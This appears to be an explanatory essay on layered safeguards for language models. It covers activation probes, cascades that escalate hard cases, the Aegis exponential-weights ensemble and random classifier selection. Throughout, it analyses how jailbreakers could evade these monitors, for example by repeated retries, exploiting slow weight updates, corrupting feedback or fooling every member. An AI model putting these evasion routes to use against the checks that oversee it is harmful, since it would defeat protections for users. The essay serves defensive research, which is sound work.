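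In a description of the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as layers in addition to classifiers. Offline monitoring could catch some of what a first stage wrongly clears, but only after the user has received the answer.

### How the probe works

A language model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token it reads or writes. A linear probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up:

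zₜ = w · aₜ + b,

where aₜ holds the activations at token t, and zₜ is the log-odds that the exchange is harmful. The guarded model has already computed aₜ, so the probe adds only this sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

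The score must be usable while the answer is still being written, but the training labels describe whole exchanges. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless sentences, and only one may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe to give that shared opening a score of 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error by the probe's estimate of harm at that point, so a low score on a harmless opening carries almost no penalty. They also average the log-odds over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word can't trigger a flag. Removing either change let more jailbreaks through.

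On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions, so it is better suited to escalating messages than to refusing them.

### Escalating the hard cases

Anthropic's first stage escalates whatever looks harmful. Other designs escalate the inputs that the first classifier is likely to get wrong and accept its decision on the rest. That classifier can then refuse messages as well as clear them, so some of its false alarms reach users.

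#### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade has two thresholds on a probe's score. The system passes messages that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model with a classification prompt, for a decision.

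Sending 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash, but the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The error measure counts a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean fewer missed attacks.

Google has deployed probes in Gemini that draw on this work. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

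#### SafeRoute

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combined two guard models from Meta, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers ran both on labelled examples and marked an example as hard if the small model was wrong and the large one right. They then trained a router to recognise hard examples from the small model's last layer. This router predicts only whether using the large model would help, unlike one that sorts messages by type of harm.

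On one test set, only 5.27% of examples were hard in this sense. An ideal router that sent exactly those to the large model would reach an F1 of 81.5, compared with 67.0 for the small model and 70.9 for the large one. The real router scored 73.1. Over six test sets, it sent 19.7% of examples to the large model. Its average F1 was 75.5, about the same as the large model's 75.0, and it took roughly half the time. Lee and colleagues re-ran every experiment after finding an error in how they formatted the small model's input, and their main conclusions held.

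#### Why uncertainty is a poor guide

A simpler rule is to escalate when the cheap classifier is unsure. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in what it describes as the first cascade of probes and language-model monitors. The rule fails when the probe is confident and wrong. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a probe confidently rated a question about damaging someone's car as low-stakes. The question ranked 100th of 128 inputs by uncertainty, so the rule did not send it to the stronger model, which would have judged it correctly.

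Pona and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the benefit of escalating,

v(x, y) = P₂(y | x) − P₁(y | x),

where y is the correct label and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the safety probe and the stronger model give it. The system escalates when the predicted value exceeds a threshold. With at most 35% of inputs escalated, this raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the uncertainty rule.

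They also compared two ways of using the stronger model's score. Replacing the probe's score with it helps when the stronger model is closer to the truth and hurts when it isn't, while a plain average of the two scores halves both effects. Anthropic's weighted average similarly limits both effects, but an attacker who lowers the probe's score benefits twice, because the input is less likely to be escalated and the combined score is lower if it is.

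Pona and colleagues can guarantee, with 90% confidence, that the share of escalated inputs stays within a budget. The guarantee assumes that future inputs resemble the calibration data, and an attacker can break that assumption. The second probe reads the same activations as the first, so both may well misclassify the same inputs.

### Do a probe and a text classifier fail differently?

When the stages of a cascade make different errors, the cascade produces fewer false flags, and a combined score in the second stage is more accurate. The cascade still misses any harmful message that the first stage clears.

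SafeRoute's results allow a rough estimate of how often two text classifiers miss the same harmful prompts. The small Meta model missed 31% of harmful prompts overall. Based on the recall of each model and of the ideal router, it missed 71% of the prompts that the larger Meta model missed and 74% of those that a larger IBM model missed. Both figures would be 31% if the misses were independent. Pairing the small model with one from a different company did not visibly reduce the overlap here.

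Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers ranked the red-teaming exchanges. The Haiku classifier's ranking agreed less with the probe's than with a smaller text classifier's. This fits the earlier finding that adding the probe helped more than adding a second text classifier. The probe and the text classifiers were trained on the same exchanges, so different training examples can't explain the result. But the probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than either text classifier, so some of its contribution may come from that model's size. A text classifier of the same size might add as much.

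Kramár and colleagues report how often their chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed different kinds of attack:

| Harmful inputs | Missed by the probe | Missed by Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short, direct requests | 9% | 9% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3% | 6% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 26% | 14% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | 2% | 9% |
| New jailbreaks written by a language model | 42% | 21% |

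The probe and Flash have different strengths. In a cascade, the probe's weaknesses matter more, because Flash can correct it only on inputs where the probe's score falls between the thresholds. The probe did best on known jailbreaks and worst on new ones, which is worrying in a first stage because attackers adapt. The table doesn't show how often both missed the same input.

Probes take little compute and can still be accurate. In preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield et al., 2025), they outperformed both small guard models and much larger language models used as monitors. Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The evidence for this is mixed. The simpler probe in the seven-member stack failed against prompts adapted to it. Anthropic's probe reads every layer and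 scores the answer as well as the prompt, and the cascade built on it held up well under red-teaming. But the red-teamers attacked the whole system, so it is unclear how much of the resistance came from the probe and how much from the text classifier or Claude itself.

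## Weighting classifiers by their past record

Routers and cascades choose a classifier based on the message. Nvidia's Aegis, the random-selection system that Ghosh and colleagues introduced in 2024, chooses based on the classifiers' past records instead. The method comes from prediction with expert advice, a branch of learning theory in which a learner follows a panel of experts without knowing in advance which is best. The theory provides a guarantee that holds even when an adversary chooses the messages, so the method seems well suited to jailbreaks.

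### How Aegis chooses

Aegis has three members. Two are versions of Llama Guard that Nvidia trained further on its own data. The "defensive" version treats the ambiguous label "needs caution" as unsafe, and the "permissive" version treats it as safe. The third is NeMo43B, a larger Nvidia model that learned from the same data. Each member starts with a weight of 1. For every message, the system takes four steps:

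1. It runs all K members and collects their verdicts.
2. It draws one member, with a probability equal to that member's share of the total weight, and uses its verdict.
3. It receives the correct verdict from a person or another model.
4. It multiplies the weight of each member i by e^(−ηℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is the member's loss on this message and η is the learning rate.

If a wrong verdict has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, only the members that were wrong lose weight. This algorithm is called exponential weights, or Hedge.

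Suppose that η is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), so that each error halves a member's weight. Three rounds with classifiers A, B and C might go like this:

| Message | Wrong members | Chances of drawing A, B, C | Chance of a wrong verdict | New weights of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33% | 0.5, 1, 1 |
| Harmless | C | 20%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 0.5, 1, 0.5 |
| Harmful | A and C | 25%, 50%, 25% | 50% | 0.25, 1, 0.25 |

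The system's expected number of errors is 0.33 + 0.40 + 0.50 = 1.23. B, the best member, made none, so the regret is 1.23. Drawing members with equal chances would have given 1.33 expected errors, so learning has reduced the total by only 0.10 so far. In the fourth round, the system will have a two-in-three chance of using B. Aegis learns much more slowly. At its learning rate of 0.05, an error reduces a member's weight by about 5%, so it takes 14 errors to halve it.

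### The regret bound

For losses between 0 and 1 and a suitable learning rate, the expected regret after T messages is at most

√(T ln K / 2).

The proof follows the total weight of all members:

1. The total starts at K. If the best member's losses add up to L\*, its final weight is e^(−ηL\*), so the final total is at least that large.
2. Each round multiplies the total by the average of e^(−ηℓᵢ), taken over the members with their draw probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, shows that this factor is at most e^(−ηm + η²/8), where m is the system's expected loss in that round.
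3. After T rounds the total is therefore at most K × e^(−ηM + η²T/8), where M is the system's expected loss over all rounds.
4. Combining the two limits on the final total and taking logarithms gives M − L\* ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.
5. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln K / T), which gives the bound.

The system's expected loss is high only when much of the weight is on members that are wrong. The total weight then shrinks, but it cannot fall below the weight of the best member.

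The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves a bound twice as large and leaves the tighter analysis as an exercise. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(T ln K).

With three members and 1,680 messages, the size of the dataset in Nvidia's experiment, the bound is about 30 more errors than the best member makes. Aegis's learning rate of 0.05 is close to the ideal 0.072 and raises the bound only to 32. With the learning rate adjusted for a million messages, the bound is about 741 extra errors, or fewer than one per thousand messages.

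### What randomness adds

Suppose the service always used the member with the largest weight. An adversary who knew the weights could send messages on which that member is wrong and the other two are right. The service would then err on all 1,680 messages. Only one member errs on each message, so the three members make 1,680 errors in total, and the best of them makes at most 560. The regret is therefore at least 1,120, compared with 30 for the random draw. The same argument applies to every deterministic rule for choosing one member, because the adversary can calculate the choice in advance. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, concludes that a learner needs randomness to do well against such an adversary.

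Randomising resists an adversary in the sense that the bound holds even if the adversary knows the algorithm, the current weights and every past draw, as long as the next draw stays secret. If the adversary writes a message to fool the member most likely to be drawn, the message gets through only when the system draws that member, but the member loses weight either way.

A deterministic rule that combines verdicts is much less vulnerable than one that picks a single member. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* analyses a weighted majority vote that reduces a member's weight by a share ε after each error. The vote makes at most

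2L\*/(1 − ε) + (2 ln K)/ε

errors, where L\* is now the number of errors by the best member. If the best of three members makes 100 errors, then ε = 0.1 limits the vote to 244, while the random draw makes at most 130 in expectation over 1,680 messages. Compared with a sensible vote, randomness therefore improves the guarantee by a factor of about two.

### Why low regret allows jailbreaks

Regret compares the system with its best single member, so it can be zero even when every attack succeeds. Suppose the fourth message in the example above is a jailbreak that fools A, B and C. The system is certain to let it through, but B would have done the same, so the regret stays at 1.23. All three weights halve, which leaves the chances of drawing each member unchanged. An attacker could send the same prompt a thousand times and succeed every time without increasing the regret.

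Even when one member would catch a jailbreak, a different member may be drawn. If one member consistently has a better record than the others, the exponential weights algorithm gradually puts almost all the weight on it, and the combined system ends up with that member's blind spots.

The bound also concerns only the total number of errors, not how serious each one is. If 1,680 messages include ten serious jailbreaks, the system could miss all ten and still stay well within its allowance of 30 extra errors. An operator can assign a larger loss to a missed attack than to a false flag, but the guarantee would still cover only the total, so an attacker who needs just one harmful answer can succeed even when the average loss is low.

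### Feedback as a target

The weights are only as reliable as the feedback. Ghosh and colleagues expect a compliance team to provide it, and suggest using a language model as the judge as a less ideal substitute, since it may make mistakes or fail to follow the operator's policy. Suppose a jailbreak fools this judge along with A and C, but B flags it. The judge marks the message as harmless, so B loses weight even though it was right, while A and C keep theirs. Over time, the system shifts weight towards the classifier that agrees most with the judge, including when the judge is wrong.

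Nvidia used GPT-4 to judge the Aegis members in its experiment. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts about severe risks, GPT-4 was right 89% of the time, while the three members scored between 97% and 100%.

An attacker may also corrupt the feedback directly, for example if the service learns from users' reports and appeals. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, studied how much harm this can do. In their model, each member has a fixed average loss, the best member leads the next by a gap Δ, and an adversary can alter the feedback by a total amount C. A version of exponential weights with a falling learning rate then has an expected regret of the order of

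(ln K)/Δ + C.

No algorithm can avoid the dependence on C. If the adversary makes two members look identical for the first C rounds, the learner can only guess between them. When one member is always right and the other always wrong, 200 rounds of false feedback cause at least 100 errors on average. But the damage grows only in proportion to the amount of corruption, and a few false reports can't permanently ruin the weights.

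It can be even smaller if the feedback is accurate and the attacker instead sends prompts that fool the best member. For losses altered this way, *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) proves a bound that grows only with the square root of C.

### One classifier between learning phases

Running every member and checking every verdict is expensive, so Aegis learns only part of the time. During a learning phase, it draws members and updates their weights until the regret levels off. The best member then moderates alone for a much longer period, while staff monitor its performance, until the next learning phase. If learning phases lasted 1,000 messages and the periods between them 99,000, a single fixed classifier would judge 99% of traffic.

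During those periods there is no draw for an attacker to guess, and the regret bound doesn't apply. An attacker who attacks only between learning phases has no effect on the weights unless the monitoring staff notice. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in systems that choose a language model for each prompt. If a system collects feedback only on prompts that arrive at set times, an adversary can send unrepresentative prompts at those times, and the regret may grow in proportion to T.

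Their remedy is to look back over all past prompts and request feedback on the most informative ones. With feedback on m of T prompts, their regret bound grows as T/√m, so four times as much feedback halves the bound on average regret per prompt. They tested answer quality, not safety, but Aegis could use the same idea by also requesting feedback on messages from the long periods between learning phases.

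Another way to save computation is to keep drawing a member for every message but run only that member. The system then observes only that member's loss, which it divides by the probability of the draw to avoid a bias against members it rarely draws. For this method, called Exp3, Hartline gives a bound of 2.63√(TK ln K), or about 196 extra errors in the example with 1,680 messages, compared with 30 when every member runs. Exp3 still needs feedback on every message.

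### Opponents who react

Regret compares the system with each member on the messages that actually arrived. But an attacker who reacts to verdicts would have sent different messages if the service had used a different classifier. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret then loses much of its meaning. It describes an odd situation in which the opponent reacts to the learner's real choices while the learner secretly makes other ones. They propose a different measure:

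policy regret = the system's expected total loss − the smallest total loss that any one member would have had if the system had used it from the start.

For the second quantity, the opponent reacts to that member's verdicts.

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. In a moderation version of their proof, an attacker finds out which member judged the first message. If it was A, the attacker sends jailbreaks that fool all three members from then on. Otherwise the attacker leaves, and the system makes no more errors. Aegis draws A first with a probability of one third, so over 1,680 messages it makes about 560 errors on average. If it had used B from the start, it would have made none, so its policy regret is about 560. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all three members are always right or wrong together. The same attack works against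 any learner, since every learner has to make a first choice.

This opponent is artificial, and weaker ones are easier to handle. If the opponent reacts only to the last few choices, a learner can keep each drawn member for a batch of messages before drawing again. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) shows that the best achievable policy regret over T messages then grows roughly as T^(2/3), compared with √T against an opponent who doesn't react at all. For a million messages, and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. Keeping a member for a whole batch also gives an attacker a fixed target, and the assumption of a short memory doesn't hold for attackers who keep notes on what worked.

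Researchers disagree about how meaningful ordinary regret is when an opponent adapts to the learner. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) holds that it has no natural interpretation in this case. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* considers it meaningful when the learner's choices have little effect on how well the best option does overall. That condition fits ordinary users, who mostly send the same messages whichever classifier is running, but not someone probing the system.

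#### Exploiting a good record

An attacker can also exploit how slowly the weights change. Suppose A has made 50 errors and B has made 100, and the attacker finds a jailbreak that fools only A. With Aegis's learning rate of 0.05, this prompt would get through about 52 times before the weight had moved almost entirely to B, even with perfect feedback on each attempt. A higher rate would barely help, because A would still have to make 50 more errors before its record was as bad as B's.

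Hartline describes a game in which the opponent plans from the start to behave one way for the first half and another way for the second. Exponential weights keeps relying on outdated averages, so the opponent earns about one point per round, whereas a fixed strategy against a learner who responds optimally would earn at most zero.

Algorithms with low *swap regret* resist this. For each member, they take the rounds in which they used it and check whether another member would have done better. Hartline shows how to build such an algorithm from K copies of exponential weights, and proves that in games with finitely many actions and known payoffs for both sides, no opponent can gain a lasting advantage over it by planning ahead. Aegis doesn't use an algorithm of this kind, and even low swap regret would not stop a jailbreak that fools every member.

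### What Nvidia tested

Ghosh and colleagues tested the combined system on the 1,680 texts in OpenAI's moderation dataset, presented one at a time. The system learned from GPT-4's verdicts rather than the dataset's own labels. They ran the plain algorithm with a learning rate of 0.05 and a "perturbed" version with a rate of 0.26, averaging the perturbed version's results over 20 trials. Both versions approached the performance of the best member. The plain version could stay with a member long after its performance had dropped, while the perturbed version did better when the best member changed.

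The F1 scores of the individual members show what a learner could gain:

| Member | OpenAI moderation data | ToxicChat | Nvidia's test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, defensive | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Llama Guard, permissive | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| NeMo43B, defensive | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

The best member depends on the data, which is a good reason to learn from experience. An operator who chose NeMo43B for its results on Nvidia's test set would get an F1 of 0.71 on the OpenAI data, where the best member scored 0.77. But even a learner that found the best member immediately would score only 0.77, and the original Llama Guard scored 0.76 without any of Nvidia's training or weighting.

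This experiment involved no attacker. The paper's jailbreak tests cover only single models, before and after Nvidia's training, with two automated attack methods. Against the first method, the training reduced the attack success rate from 67% to 33% for Llama Guard and from 89% to 0% for NeMo43B. The second method never succeeded against any of the four models. These tests were small. The first method had 30 prompts, and the 89% figure is given exactly as 88.88%, which is not a possible share of 30, so at least one result must rest on a different number of attempts.

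If these rates hold, a random draw would let through more attacks of the first kind than NeMo43B does alone, since the draw sometimes picks Llama Guard. Learning could make this worse. Accurate feedback on the OpenAI data would favour the permissive Llama Guard, which had the best F1 on that data, but the trained Llama Guard was the weaker model against jailbreaks. Ghosh and colleagues do not specify which of the two Llama Guard versions they attacked.

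### The perturbed version

The perturbation is the random change to the weights that, according to Ghosh and colleagues, makes the system harder to attack. The published formula does not support this claim. It updates each weight as

new weight = old weight × e^(−ηℓᵢ) + e^(−e^(−1/η)).

With η at 0.26, the last term equals about 0.98 for every member and every message. It is supposed to be random noise from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on one side, but the formula contains nothing random, so an attacker could calculate the term as easily as the operator.

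Adding a constant makes old evidence fade and keeps every member in use. If three members err on 10%, 20% and 30% of messages, their average weights would settle near 43, 21 and 14, so the system would draw them about 55%, 27% and 18% of the time. It would keep making errors on about 16% of messages instead of approaching the best member's 10%. Over 1,680 messages, that is about 107 more errors than the best member would make. This excess grows in proportion to the traffic, so the √T guarantee no longer holds. However, the system adapts faster when the best member changes, which fits what Nvidia observed. The formula may be a misprint, and the software may have used real noise.

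A correct version of the perturbation would add no protection either. The standard method gives each member a score of −η times its total loss, adds separate Gumbel noise to each score, and picks the member with the highest result. Hartline notes that this is equivalent to exponential weights. It picks each member with the same probability as the plain algorithm, so an attacker is no more uncertain about the choice. The system also has to draw new noise for every message. If it draws the noise only once, at the start, Hartline's guarantee covers only inputs fixed in advance, not those chosen by an attacker who adapts.

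### Later work

In *AEGIS2.0*, Nvidia's next paper in the series, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) trained single guard models, the best of which performed about as well as WildGuard. They refer to the earlier project as a dataset and a set of models, and their list of contributions includes no ensemble that learns from its record. They use voting only to prepare the training data, where three language models decide by majority whether an answer is harmful.

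*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes retraining the classifier itself as another way to learn after deployment. The system looks for inputs unlike its training data, treats them as possible new jailbreaks, and updates a single guard model on them. It recognised 96% of unfamiliar jailbreaks as unfamiliar, and after a median of two updates it blocked all the attacks in the test. Its F1 on ordinary data was 85% after the updates, compared with 80% for Llama Guard updated in the same way. Retraining can fix a weakness that all members of an ensemble share, which changing the weights given to each member cannot. But the test used ten known jailbreak methods, and no attacker adapted to the updates.

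## Choosing a classifier at random

Systems such as Aegis choose a classifier at random to keep their regret low. A simpler reason to randomise is that an attacker who cannot know which classifier will judge an input cannot tailor the input to it. This applies even when a system chooses with equal probability between two fixed classifiers. Randomising protects a service only if an input tailored to one classifier usually fails against the others and no classifier is much easier to fool than the rest. Failed attempts must also have consequences for the attacker, who could otherwise keep trying.

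### A spam filter with a hundred weightings

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008), in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, tried the idea on SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter. Its 619 rules each give an email a score, and the filter compares the total with a threshold. They computed 100 sets of weights for the rules, each from a different random sample of 1,000 emails, and had the filter pick one set at random, with equal chances. Their simulated spammer knew all 100 sets and could lower any rule's score. For each email, the spammer gained 5 if it got through and lost an amount equal to the total reduction in scores.

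When the spammer changed nothing, the filter missed 0.97% of spam on average. It missed 19.55% when the spammer knew which weights were in use, and 11.21% when the spammer knew only the 100 possibilities. Hiding the choice prevented 43% of the misses, and false flags stayed at 0.69%.

This protection depends on the cost of editing an email. In an example from Biggio and colleagues, getting an email through is worth 5 to the spammer, evading filter A costs 3, and evading both A and B costs 6. A spammer who knows that A is running evades it and makes a profit of 2. If A and B are equally likely to be running, evading only A costs 3 for an expected gain of 2.5, and evading both costs 6 for a certain gain of 5. Both options lose money, so the spammer leaves the email unedited and the filter catches it. If getting through were worth 20, evading both would bring a profit of 14, compared with an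 expected 7 for evading only A, so the spammer would evade both and choosing a filter at random would not stop the email.

Jailbreaks may be closer to the second case, because a harmful answer can be very valuable to the attacker and rewording a prompt takes little effort. The experiment also allowed only one attempt per email, and Biggio and colleagues simulated the lower scores without editing any real emails.

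### Even odds or none

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, found that the best policy for a service with two classifiers is usually either to pick each one equally often or to always use the same one, depending on the kind of attack. Picking the better classifier only somewhat more often is usually not the best policy.

In a targeted attack, the attacker writes an input to fool one particular classifier. The input gets through if the service draws that classifier. If the service draws the other one, Vorobeychik and Li assume that the input still gets through with probability 1 − Δ, where Δ is the share of all inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. When the service picks A with probability p, the success rates are

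- 1 − (1 − p)Δ for an input aimed at A
- 1 − pΔ for an input aimed at B.

The attacker targets whichever classifier is more likely to be chosen, so the service does best by choosing each with equal probability, which limits the attacker's success rate to 1 − Δ/2.

If two classifiers disagree on 10% of inputs and one is chosen at random with equal probability, the attack still succeeds 95% of the time. Good classifiers rarely disagree, so in this model random choice protects least when both are accurate. Vorobeychik and Li don't take this as a reason to use bad classifiers. The model may be too pessimistic about jailbreaks, since two classifiers can agree on nearly all ordinary messages and still have different weaknesses.

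In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tampers with a broad range of inputs without tailoring them to either classifier. Choosing a classifier at random doesn't hinder this attacker, and it adds the weaker classifier's ordinary errors, so the service should usually run the more accurate one all the time. Someone who copies a well-known jailbreak from a website is more like this attacker than a targeted one. A public chatbot faces both kinds, so its best policy depends on which does more damage.

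Vorobeychik and Li also considered keeping a single classifier secret instead. They proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn a close copy from its verdicts. If the service instead picks between two classifiers at random, the attacker's best copy still errs on a share Δ × min(p, 1 − p) of inputs, which is 5% for an even draw in the example above. In their experiments on email, this advantage shrank as the defender trained on more data, because the two classifiers became more alike.

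### When a draw beats the better classifier

In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved exactly when choosing at random between two classifiers helps. They assume an attacker who knows both classifiers and the probability of choosing each. The attacker can pick from many versions of each input but must commit to one before the classifier is chosen. In moderation, a classifier's risk is the share of harmful requests that have at least one version that gets past it.

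Suppose 100 harmful requests fall into five groups. The table shows how many get through if the service always uses classifier A, picks A or B with equal probability, or blocks every request that either one flags.

| What the attacker can find | Requests | A alone | Even draw | Any-flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A version that fools both at once | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One version that fools A and another that fools B, but none that fools both | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
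| Only versions that fool A | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Only versions that fool B | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| No version that fools either | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 40 | 20 |

B alone would also admit 50. Choosing at random does better than either classifier alone because of the 20 requests for which the attacker has to guess whether A or B will be used. It gains nothing from the requests that can fool only one classifier, since it blocks half of those that fool only A but admits half of those that fool only B.

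Let η_A and η_B be the two risks, and let d be the share of requests on which the attacker has to bet. The draw beats the better classifier if and only if

d > |η_A − η_B|.

Choosing each classifier with equal probability is then best, and the risk is (η_A + η_B − d)/2. In the example, this is (50% + 50% − 20%)/2 = 40%.

To see why no other odds are better, suppose that the service picks A with probability p. Let b be the share of requests with a version that fools both classifiers, and let a₁ and a₂ be the shares that can fool only A and only B. The risk is

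b + d × max(p, 1 − p) + a₁p + a₂(1 − p).

As p goes from 0 to 1, this follows one straight line up to p = ½ and another after it. Its lowest value must therefore occur at p = 0 (using B alone), p = ½ (choosing A or B with equal probability), or p = 1 (using A alone).

Drawing at random between a classifier and a much weaker one does worse than using the stronger one alone. If 35 requests, instead of 10, could fool only B, then B would admit 75 and the gap between the risks would be 25 points, more than the 20 in d. An even draw would admit 52.5 requests on average, compared with 50 for A alone.

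Real safeguards can differ by much more than this. Against the first attacker in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the guard model let through 3% of attacks, and each of the other members let through at least 65%. Since d can't be larger than the smaller risk, here 3%, choosing between the guard model and any other member with equal probability would let through at least (3% + 65% − 3%)/2 = 32.5% of attacks, more than ten times as many as the guard model alone.

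#### More than two members

In a larger group, η₁ is the smallest risk of any classifier, η₂ the second smallest, and so on. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that no way of choosing among the classifiers at random can have a risk below the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on. Four classifiers with a risk of 40% each could reach 10% at best, and only if no version of a request fooled two of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that this is hard to achieve in practice because inputs that fool one classifier tend to fool others too.

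To minimize worst-case risk with three members, the operator needs to compare only ten sets of odds: each member alone, an even draw between any two, an even draw among all three, and the three draws that pick one member half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Odds learned from past accuracy, as in Aegis, can't have a lower worst-case risk than the best of these ten.

### A defence for image classifiers

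Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) had earlier claimed a much more general benefit. In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, they proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture has a better worst-case result. Their model penalizes the attacker for altering inputs, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

They also built a defence on this idea. They trained one image classifier to resist attacks and a second on altered images that fooled the first, then used the second classifier one time in five. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the pair correctly classified 55% of images under attack, compared with 42% for a single attack-resistant classifier.

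Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) overturned this result in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* by testing such pairs with a stronger attack. The measured accuracy of one pair fell from 61.1% to 40.7%, below the 45.7% of a single attack-resistant classifier.

Their later theorem explains why. The added classifier had no resistance of its own, so its risk under attack was 100%, while the resistant classifier's was 54.3%. Mixing the two could therefore help only if d exceeded 45.7% of all images. This would require that, for at least 84% of the images on which an attacker could fool the resistant classifier, no single altered version fooled both. The best odds found in tests of this defence, about nine to one, were also a warning sign, because the theorem shows that such odds can never be the only best choice for two classifiers.

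Choosing at random works better when the classifiers are about equally strong. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five small networks separately to resist attacks. Under the stronger attack, choosing among them at random classified 45.8% of images correctly, compared with 42.0% for one network. Training each new network against attacks on the whole group raised this to 47.4%. These gains are modest, and the attacker had only one attempt per image.

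### What retries do

A chatbot user can usually send a refused message again. In the example with 100 requests, 20 always get through, and another 40 get through whenever the service happens to draw the right classifier. Each attempt at one of those 40 succeeds with probability ½, so after n attempts the draw has admitted

60 − 40/2ⁿ

requests on average. The attacker doesn't need to know or guess which classifier was running, only to keep sending the same message.

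The table adds false flags and computation. It assumes that each classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, independently of the other.

| | One classifier | Even draw | Any-flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests admitted after one try | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| After two tries | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| After three tries | 50 | 55 | 20 |
| With unlimited tries | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| Harmless messages refused | 2% | 2% | 3.96% |
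| Classifiers run per message | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Choosing at random is better than using a single classifier on the first attempt, equal on the second, and worse from the third onward. With unlimited attempts, it admits any text that fools at least one member, which is as bad as a rule that blocks only when both members flag. Retrying the same text doesn't help against the other two arrangements, because they give the same verdict every time.

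Using a weak member less often only delays the attacker. A message that fools just one member gets through after 1/w attempts on average, where w is the probability of drawing that member. If the service uses that member for one message in 50, the attacker needs about 50 attempts, far fewer than the 198,000 that red-teamers made on Anthropic's latest system.

Innocent users benefit from retries too. When the classifier is chosen at random, the share of innocent messages that stay refused falls from 2% to about 1% if everyone who gets a refusal resends the message once. The service can't give innocent users this second chance without also giving it to attackers.

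#### False flags and computation

The operator could also bring the any-flag rule's false flags down to 2% by raising both thresholds until each classifier wrongly flagged about 1%. The rule would still be better than the draw on the first attempt unless the higher thresholds admitted more than 20 additional requests out of the 100. The attacker would still gain nothing by trying again.

The clearest advantage of drawing a classifier at random is that only one has to run per message. In one of Dbouk and Shanbhag's comparisons, a draw among four networks correctly classified 52.13% of images under attack. An averaged ensemble of four networks of the same design reached 52.15% with four times the computation, and a single network reached 48.7%. Randomising can therefore provide some of the benefit of several models with the computation of one when each attacker has only one attempt. Aegis doesn't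 get this saving during its learning phases, when it runs every member and could apply the any-flag rule without running any more classifiers.

### Making failed attempts expensive

One way to address retries is to penalize attackers who get caught. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, studied this for a single detector with a random threshold. In their example, an attacker guesses passwords on a server, and the detector blocks the attacker's address if the guesses come too fast. An attacker who knows a fixed threshold can guess at a rate just below it and never get caught, but when the threshold is random, guessing faster brings both a larger reward and a higher risk of being blocked.

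Let r(t) be the reward for an undetected attack of strength t, let P be the penalty for getting caught, and let D(t) be the probability that the detector catches an attack of that strength. The attacker expects to gain

(1 − D(t)) × r(t) − D(t) × P.

The attack is no longer worthwhile when D(t) is at least r(t)/(r(t) + P). The detector has to catch half of the attacks if the penalty equals the reward, and 91% if the penalty is a tenth of the reward. Stronger attacks bring larger rewards, so the detector must catch them more often than weak ones. Lisý and colleagues found that random thresholds push a rational attacker towards weaker attacks and substantially lower the defender's expected loss. In some cases the ideal strategy uses infinitely many thresholds, but a fairly small set comes close.

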